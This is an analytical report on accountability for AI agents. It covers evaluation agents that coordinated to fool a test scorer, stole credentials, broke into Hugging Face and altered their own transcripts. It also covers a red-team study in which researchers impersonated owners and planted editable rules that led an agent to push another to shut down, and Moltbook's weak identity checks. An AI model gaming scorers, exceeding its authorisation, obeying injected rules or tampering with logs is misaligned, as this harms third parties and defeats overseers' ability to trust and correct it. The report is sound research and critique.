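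Most of the projects aimed to fool the test's automatic scorer. Some required experiments that could crash the agent running them or make it fail its own task, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. One agent hesitated because it still had budget to use, then appears to have gone ahead after another told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, so a developer could hardly have controlled them by threatening them with a low score.

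The agents also made rules for the things they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or a project. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait or to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call for an activity to end. In one case, a file that a team needed vanished and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent for taking over and posted that it would hold off writing and monitor the target.

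At other times the rules did not work. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. Others ignored requests to pause. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody had wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose. METR found that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

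The agents drew an odd limit in one case. An agent that had gained access to someone's email account asked on the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request permission to see it. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

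The rules could also make a doubtful act look authorised. According to OpenAI, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems after noting that its instructions covered only the test's target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first. Subordinate agents in *Delegated Misalignment* similarly complied with their delegators, but the experimenters had set up that hierarchy, whereas OpenAI's agents had made their own.

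### Why they joined

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it wrote that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. METR found that many of the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it through the intended flaw.

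OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting what they had on the first night, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

METR had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which Reid and colleagues warn does not always match what a model is doing.

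In that reasoning, the agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Thompson rejects this excuse when people make it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. A few refused. One wrote that the others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, that this was clearly unethical, and that it would not take part.

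No agent told a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, partly because no user was present. OpenAI could give agents a channel for reporting such things, but it is hard to say how many would have used one, because none of the agents that noticed the lack of a channel looked for one.

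People's choices made the attack more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing power than customers can buy, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to find the board. During earlier training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded models for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways.

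All this makes it hard to call the break-in an example of the responsibility gap Matthias described. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but by 5 July OpenAI had seen its agents communicate, get onto the internet and take over an internal service, all without permission, and two days later it restarted the tests.

### Whether people could have kept up

At 30 seconds per item, one reviewer would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days, to read 70,000 messages and files. The messages arrived over roughly 121 hours, so five people reading round the clock could have kept pace on average. That would have required about fifteen people working in shifts, which OpenAI could have afforded.

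Thirty seconds is optimistic, though. The messages were strings of abbreviations and invented terms that even the investigators struggled to understand without context, and more than 5,000 of the items were files, most of them compressed. Traffic peaked on 11 July, so the reviewers would have fallen behind just as the attack began.

The transcripts would have taken far longer to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, which is over thirty years of full-time work.

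But OpenAI could have known that something was wrong without reading the messages. It had intended these agents to work alone, so any message between them was a warning, and software could have counted the messages. That count could have triggered a pause, as the six-point limit did at CME. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had the warning, but apparently no rule required them to act on it. Companies X, Y and Z could not use such a simple trigger, because their agents have to exchange messages to do business.

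### Tracing the attack

OpenAI also had trouble working out which agent had done what. In May and June, many of its training and test runs used the same credential for the software store, so the login did not show which agent had acted. OpenAI withdrew that credential in early July, but agents could still post to the new board under any name. Investigators could reliably connect names to agents only once they had nearly all the transcripts and could match each message to the action behind it.

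Outside OpenAI, the agents used other people's credentials, so anyone who looked only at those accounts would presumably have suspected their owners first.

Many transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, often because its computer had reset. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents had altered part of the record of their own actions. METR saw only small, obvious tests of such changes, and the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler changes, since a successful forgery might leave no trace. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had provided the altered transcripts.

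The investigators also had to trust AI models to do most of the reading. Their analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the others on the board had approved of the agent's action. METR noticed no outright lies, but it was not confident that it would have caught one. Still, three people could not have covered the material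 in six days without AI.

The evidence was also divided among three companies. Hugging Face had the traces on its own servers, and OpenAI had the transcripts. The agents had stored more files, including stolen credentials, in someone's account at a third company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI did not know that its agents were the intruders when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data.

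The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's responders to that third-party account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among its files and told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. This meant the two companies were probably looking for the same culprit. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also included the address of OpenAI's software store and the same third-party account.

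The credentials served the same purpose as customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail, though nobody had designed them for it. The match depended on the agents keeping what they had stolen, on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion, and on one company contacting the other. Company X could not count on any of this if it tried to find out what happened to its request for 500 units.

### The dispute over independence

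Once the link was public, people wanted more than OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident while the company promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences against such attacks.

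The METR and Redwood investigation was arguably not fully independent. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. It also supplied the data, since the investigators could request records but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for the analysis.

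The most serious limitation is the scope, which excluded what happened in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation, and its planned remedies. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did and why, but they could not judge how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can pass judgement, but OpenAI let outsiders judge its agents' conduct much more than its own.

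METR's investigators also could not rerun the main model to test, for example, whether different instructions would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it.

METR concedes part of the criticism. It writes that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and says the report notes every removal by OpenAI that was important to those conclusions. One removal it notes concerned how the main model was trained and used. METR also points out that OpenAI answered its questions openly and invited the team back twice to fill gaps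 in the data.

This reply is convincing about the agents' behaviour, because the report contains findings that OpenAI can't have welcomed, such as the altered transcripts. But much depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If OpenAI had not offered the third visit, METR would have published without the fuller data and probably without discovering the alterations.

OpenAI's own report also omits the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR describes part of the instructions, reporting that agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise.

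METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to log these incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's findings. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate. A voluntary scheme would let each company decide what outsiders may see, whereas public authorities can compel disclosure, as the SEC could with Knight Capital. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued it in November.

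### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. It trains its models to divide up work and share results through an official tool, and it thinks the agents carried this habit over to settings without that tool. In one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

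This position is reasonable, since companies use several agents so that they can share work. But it requires agents to tell legitimate collaborators from others, and these agents were bad at that. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

OpenAI has also changed how people and software monitor its agents. Before the incident, it used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It has isolated risky tests more thoroughly from the internet and its other systems. By late August, it had paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

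OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, specifically to detect the behaviour seen in it. The monitors may do less well against agents that disguise their reasoning. In October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

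Someone also needs to act on an alert, which OpenAI failed to ensure in June. It now plans to specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. It will count unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if nobody responds.

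The monitors themselves may take up to 30 minutes to notify anyone, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign of trouble. On 11 July, the agents went from the first confidential data to working credentials on the message board in 26 minutes. A pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent that, but more than ten hours before they ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers.

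## Agents with different owners: the Agents of Chaos study and Moltbook

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so once investigators had traced the agents, it was clear which company had to answer for them. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents take instructions from people who don't own them, or deal with agents whose owners are strangers. Two episodes from early 2026 show different parts of this problem. In a laboratory study called Agents of Chaos, the researchers knew who had sent each message, but the agents had no reliable way to decide whose instructions to follow. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, had a rule that only agents could post, but no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

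The Agents of Chaos study and Moltbook both relied on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools, memory and a scheduler so that the model can work as a personal assistant.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage. It could run any command on that machine, send email, and chat on Discord, a messaging service where people and agents shared channels. Its memory was a set of text files containing long-term notes, daily logs, its personality and its operating instructions. The agent could edit all of these, including the instructions.

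Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server belonging to one participant, Chris. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to another participant, Andy. Jarvis had a fictional owner, a graphic designer named Danny, whose mailbox the researchers filled with invented secrets. Most of the reported interactions between agents took place within one server, so the study is better evidence of how agents treat strangers than of how agents with rival owners treat each other.

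The agents were also less independent than the study's title suggests. People prompted most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owner had told them to work alone.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

A researcher named Natalie asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to list files, create new ones and transfer data. They did most of what she asked, although their owner, Andy, had not requested any of it and gained nothing from it.

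Aditya, another researcher, got much more information from Ash. After a technical fault lost an email, Aditya complained on Discord, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. Ash apologised. When Aditya then requested a table of recent emails, Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to Aditya, followed by the full text of nine other people's emails. Jarvis made a similar mistake. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one of Danny's emails, then provided the whole email, including the number.

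In a real case, Aditya would be the obvious person to blame for the deception. But the people whose emails leaked could also complain to Chris, who had connected a mailbox to a channel that outsiders could use. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to them. That advice makes it harder to blame OpenClaw's developers. The model's provider had even less control over who could reach the mailbox, though it trained a model that protects a number only when someone asks for that number specifically. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the requester or whoever built the agent without safeguards is responsible for the leak from Jarvis.

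In another case, Natalie told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked Natalie, not Chris, for confirmation. Ash then wiped its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. But Chris could still see the message in the online mailbox, and had to reinstall the software.

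Many companies rely on confirmation steps like this one to keep people in control, but such a step protects the owner only if the agent correctly identifies whose approval it needs.

Shapira and colleagues use this case to ask who is responsible. They list the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted commands, and the provider whose training left the model open to pressure. They don't say which of these is responsible. (They also describe the damage as the loss of the owner's entire mail server, which their own account of the case contradicts.) Thompson's test gives at least a partial answer. Natalie approved the reset twice, so Natalie is responsible if it was clear what Chris would lose, and Chris is responsible for making such a drastic step available to anyone who asked.

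### An owner's name in a new channel

Ash sometimes checked who was speaking. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and repeated requests that Ash had already refused, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality, change its name and give the researcher administrative access.

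The impostor is plainly the main culprit. It is less clear how much blame Chris deserves. Writing the owner's permanent ID into Ash's instructions would have made the trick harder, and Chris had not done so. On the other hand, several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before someone found the gap, so a careful owner who tested the agent a few times might have thought it safe. Shapira and colleagues treat the weakness as a fault of any system that trusts a displayed name, and point out that a fix based on Discord's IDs would not help on services without stable ones. Company Z would face the same problem if its agent accepted an order because the sender called itself Y's broker. (Proposals for verifiable agent identities address this.)

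### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

A researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the document stayed on a website where Negev could keep editing it. Negev later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, the Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the date, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email trying to get it to shut down. Ash also enforced a list of banned members that Negev had added, and removed several people from the server, including Natalie.

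Ash then sent the link to Jarvis and explained the rules, though neither the document nor any person had told Ash to. This gave Negev a possible way to influence a second agent. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis obeyed the rules, so they showed how an unsafe practice could spread between agents, but not what harm it might do.

Suppose Jarvis had obeyed and deleted a customer's files on the next holiday. Jarvis's owner would never have dealt with Negev, and Chris had not authorized Ash to make rules for Jarvis. Negev should answer for writing the rule. Chris would have a better excuse than in the earlier cases, because the link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the text behind it changed.

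Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text, so no fix can make it reliably tell them apart. If they are right, it would be unreasonable to expect a provider to prevent every attack that exploits this. It would be fairer to expect the provider to warn about these attacks and owners to limit what an agent can do after it has been fooled.

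Agents of Chaos concludes that responsibility for agents is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. The claim about attribution seems too strong for the study's own cases, where the researchers could name the person behind every attack. They lacked an agreed way to divide the blame among the people they had identified.

### Failed attacks and the limits of the study

The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to broadcast a disguised message that told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. It also rejected the same instructions in a picture, and more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake system tags. An agent refused to forge an email's sender, even though Natalie made the exercise sound harmless. Jarvis had given away Danny's bank details but refused to alter them in the stored emails.

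In another failed attack, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be the real Andy and saying that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both agents dismissed the email as manipulation. They then confirmed this by messaging Andy's Discord account, which the thief would have controlled if the story had been true. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both had relied on the same account.

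The two agents did better when Natalie asked them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, but when they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that Natalie was testing them both in the same way. Mira agreed to be more careful and asked Andy for guidance. No researcher had told them to compare their experiences, but they had the same owner and ran on the same model, so they had less to disagree about than agents owned by two strangers would.

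Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these weaknesses exist, and one example is enough to do that. They did not try to measure how often agents fail, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The cases also cannot show whether Claude is safer than Kimi, because different people attacked the agents in different ways. The attackers were experts looking for weaknesses, and the system's setup did not follow its developers' security advice. An owner who followed that advice would have been much less exposed.

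Even in the study's small laboratory, an owner mistook a person's doing for the agents' own, which was a larger problem on Moltbook. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing.

### Moltbook's missing checks

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, but people are only supposed to read it, while their agents post, comment and vote. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts claimed that their authors were conscious, announced a new religion or called for the end of humanity, and screenshots of them spread around the world.

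Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found this had exposed about 1.5 million API keys, the codes that agents used in place of passwords. According to the news site 404 Media, anyone could use the database to post as any agent. A malicious post under an agent's name was therefore poor evidence against its owner.

The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, though some owners may have had one agent and others thousands. The site set no limit, so owners could register more agents with a simple program. Many of the registered agents probably did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of posts.

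Even without the leak, the site could not stop people from posting. Posting required a key, which an owner could use as easily as the agent could. Moltbook later added a puzzle in garbled text that language models solve faster than people, but a person can give the puzzle to a model and then post whatever they like.

Some researchers nonetheless accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions. If that is wrong, research on how agents behave on Moltbook may partly describe how people behave.

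### Agents that warn one another

This matters for a more hopeful finding about norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines whether agents correct each other when one posts risky instructions, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents.

Manik and Wang sorted posts and comments by keyword. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained a cue such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. A comment counted as "norm enforcement" if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Other comments counted as endorsement, toxicity or neither. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. They conclude that the agents regulate one another to some extent without anyone in charge. They show the difference in a chart, but in the text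 they neither state its size nor report a statistical test.

The method can show that certain words tend to appear together, but a warning word in a reply doesn't always mean disagreement. If one agent writes "you must never run code from strangers" and another replies "yes, that is very risky", the method would count a risky instruction and a correction, even though the agents agree. Manik and Wang also could not see whether any agent followed an instruction, or whether a warning stopped an agent from following one.

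Even real warnings might not show that the agents had developed norms together. Providers train their models to caution people about dangerous requests, and a model may do the same on a forum. People might also have written the warnings. Manik and Wang assume that agents wrote everything in their data, an assumption Li set out to test.

### What posting rhythms can show

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, looked at when accounts posted. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions at the time set a minimum of four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make the intervals less regular.

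To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average four hours and give a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

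Li collected almost 227,000 posts from the site's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest as in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous:

| Theme | First account's timing | Li's verdict |
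|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | People |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | People |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | People |
| Hostility to humanity | In between (0.88) | People, because such posts became seven times rarer after an outage |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | The site's own suggestions to agents |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | Unclear |

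None of the six started with a clearly autonomous account. But an agent can post at uneven times without human involvement, because it decides at each visit whether to post. If it visits on a perfect schedule and posts at random on one visit in ten, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − 0.1, or about 0.95, just below the human-influenced range. Any tendency to post in bursts, for instance when the forum is lively, could raise it into that range, and so could faulty schedules. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run before the researchers installed an upgrade on 10 February, the last day of Li's data.

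The opposite mistake is also possible, since a person can write posts and release them on a timer. Or an owner can tell an agent to preach a religion and then leave it to post on schedule. The timing would make that agent look autonomous, although its owner had chosen what it preached.

Li had no accounts whose true authors were known, so the method had to be checked indirectly. An earlier version of the paper reported that irregular accounts also had more promotional content and more throwaway owner accounts. With more data and a stricter measure, Li found no significant link between timing and either of these. The remaining evidence comes from the outage at the start of February, when Moltbook closed to deal with the leak and cancelled every key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to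 mean that people renewed their keys and returned first.

However, Li's account of this test is inconsistent. The revised paper gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 54.8%, so the 36.9% seems to be left over from the earlier version. Li says in one place that autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to renew their keys, but in another that they didn't need this help and came back before people did. The data also include 101 comments dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

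The decline in hostile posts is also weak evidence that humans wrote them. Talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold over the same period, and Li does not attribute that decline to people. Some themes may just have become less popular.

Still, people were plausibly behind much of what went viral. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California found that several famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Li's results also suggest human involvement, but they cannot establish who wrote any particular post.

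Li's evidence of coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do that by chance. Li also attributes all four accounts to one person, but that is less certain because accounts can act together without sharing an owner, and these four accounts' comments were no more alike than other accounts' were.

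Li's method also cannot show whether agents wrote the warnings that Manik and Wang counted, because it measures the timing of posts and the warnings were comments.

### Missing rules and unknown authors

Ash ran into both problems at once. After the email reset, it posted its account of events on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although Ash had acted at Natalie's request and the secret was hers. The two agents had no common rule about what counted as theft, and Chris had nowhere to appeal. Readers of the list also couldn't tell whether an agent had come up with the accusation or a person had written it as a joke.

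Resolving the accusation of theft would have required both a way to verify who made it and an agreed rule on what counts as theft. Company Y's order for 5,000 components also requires both verified identity and agreed rules. If the three companies never agreed on who may change a quantity, a perfect record will show that Y's agent changed it, but not whether it was entitled to. If they did agree, but someone has stolen Y's key, the record will wrongly attribute the change to Y.

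Reid and colleagues' tiers are hard to apply to Moltbook. Like a federated setting, it had an operator and a rule that applied to everyone, but its checks were so weak that users had as little reason to trust each other as they would on the open internet.

Moltbook, which Meta bought in March, now lets owners verify themselves by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the site listed 2.92 million registered agents at the start of October, and only 7.3% of them were verified and linked to a person.

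Such a link would be enough for some purposes. If an account libels someone and its owner is responsible for whatever it posts, the victim doesn't need to find out whether the owner or the agent wrote the words. Verifying the owner doesn't help researchers who want to know whether agents turn hostile without prompting, because they need to know which of the two wrote the post.

A small group of agents can have both rules and known owners. The Indian Express's *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a dinner for technology founders and investors in New York, where 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The host, Dorothy Chang, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and told the agents to share only what their owners had allowed. If an agent had broken these rules, she could have raised it with its owner at the dinner.

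## Whether a harm can be traced to one agent: a theorem and a benchmark

Even if X, Y and Z know who owns every agent and have agreed on who may change a quantity, they may still disagree about which agent caused the order for 5,000 components. *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, argues that for some systems of people and agents no fair division of responsibility exists, however good the records are, but the proof of its theorem has a serious gap. Other researchers have tested how often an AI model can name the agent at fault from the logs of failed tasks. Their experiments show real progress on short logs and much less on long ones.

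### Four conditions on a fair allocation

The paper treats people and AI agents as points in a network, with an arrow from one to another if the first influences what the second does. The theorem uses two scores for each agent, both between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from people's wishes. Epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that outsiders cannot predict. The two scores are multiplied to give compound autonomy, so an agent that scores 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81.

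People and agents then receive shares of responsibility for an outcome. The paper calls an allocation legitimate if it meets four conditions:

- Attributability: nobody gets a share unless their action affected how likely the outcome was.
- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted. Someone who could see a 30% chance bears at most 30% of the responsibility.
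- Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches a set minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to mean anything.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The impossibility arises only in feedback loops that include both a person and an AI agent. The order that passed from X to Y to Z in a few seconds involved no such loop, so the theorem does not apply to it, however fast or opaque the agents were.

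Suppose instead that the order grows over several weeks. X's manager sets a spending limit, X's agent orders up to the limit, and Y's agent then offers a discount on larger orders. The manager sees the discount and raises the limit. Eventually the order reaches 5,000 units. Z just ships what Y asks for.

Only the loop produced this outcome, so under Attributability only its three members can have a share of the responsibility. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict what the others will do, and an autonomous agent is hard to predict. The paper proves that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 minus the lowest compound autonomy among the loop's AI agents. If both AI agents have a compound autonomy of 0.81, the limit is 0.19. Three shares of at most 0.19 add up to at most 0.57, but Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so at least 43% of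 the responsibility cannot go to anyone.

In general, this contradiction arises in a loop with n members when the lowest compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n. This threshold is the "accountability horizon" of the title. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the agents scored 0.8 and 0.7, their compound autonomy would be 0.56. Each share would then be capped at 0.44, so three shares could add up to 1.

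### Problems with the proof and the conditions

The gap is in the cap on foresight. The paper infers a limit on how probable the outcome can look to people from a limit on how much information they have about an agent. But someone can predict a frequent outcome without any insight into the agent. If nine out of ten such arrangements with Y have ended in an oversized order, X's manager can expect another with 90% confidence, far above the supposed cap of 19%. A related formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the cap does not.

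The Foreseeability Bound is also much stricter than ordinary ideas of blame. If a driver who speeds round a bend has a 1% chance of knocking down a garden wall and does so, most people would hold the driver fully responsible. The bound allows the driver a share of only 1% and leaves the other 99% unassigned. The conditions can therefore conflict in everyday cases with no AI or feedback loop, which contradicts the paper's statement that systems without such loops always have a legitimate allocation. To show that legitimate allocations exist, the paper assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1, but in this case the total is only 0.01.

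Adding up probabilities in this way also raises the threshold with each new member of a loop, because each member brings an extra share. Responsibility would then be easier to allocate when more members are involved, which is the opposite of Thompson's problem of many hands. An allocation can also meet all four conditions and still be of little use. In the example with a cap of 0.44, at least 56% of the responsibility would go to two pieces of software instead of a person.

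In the paper's simulations of 3,000 random networks, responsibility went unassigned in every network above the threshold and in none below it. This result was almost guaranteed, because the program calculated the unassigned part with the theorem's own formula. The paper acknowledges that the simulations check only internal consistency. Its worked examples use illustrative scores, which put a hospital system at 0.175 and a trading system at 0.621, both below their threshold of 0.667. In the trading example, 10% of the responsibility goes unassigned only after the paper raises the agents' autonomy to 0.70.

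There are few published responses. Robert Blanchette, who reports deriving the same result independently, applies it to court cases on criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and AI-assisted medicine. He supports withholding authority wherever attribution is impossible. An article on AIhub does not discuss the theorem but warns that blaming a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from people's decisions about training, permissions and deployment. In the example, X's manager raised the limit week after week, and whether the manager could foresee the result depends on much more than the agents' autonomy.

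### What a legal system could give up

Even if the proof were sound, the law would not have to satisfy all four conditions. Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, drops the Foreseeability Bound. A court could make Y pay for whatever its agent orders, even if nobody at Y could have predicted the order.

Joint liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, departs further from the conditions. The paper cites it in support of Completeness because it leaves no part of the loss unassigned. But if Z could claim the full amount from either X or Y, each would have a share of 1, and the shares would add up to 2 even though Z would collect only once. Each share would also exceed the cap on foresight.

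A legal system could instead leave part of the responsibility unassigned and let insurance or a public fund cover the loss. If the law needed to allocate only half of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to 0.83, and agents with a compound autonomy of 0.81 would fall below it. The paper objects that nobody could distinguish such a system from one that had failed to find the people responsible. That is a fair concern about blame, but the insurance or fund would still compensate Z for its loss.

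So a repaired version of the theorem would matter more for punishment than for compensation. A court that wanted to punish X's manager would have good reason to ask what the manager could have foreseen, and the answer might leave a responsibility gap.

Companies might also stay below the threshold by making their agents more predictable. If Y's agent had to announce its discounts in advance, its epistemic autonomy might fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which would lower its compound autonomy to 0.63. According to the paper, transparency cannot help unless it reduces autonomy. This is true largely by definition, because the paper counts an agent as less autonomous when others can predict it better, even if it can still do all the same things.

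### Finding the faulty step in 184 logs

The theorem assumes that the causes of an outcome are known. In practice, someone has to find them in the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labelled with a responsible agent and a decisive step. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by software and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed systems and average about 52 steps.

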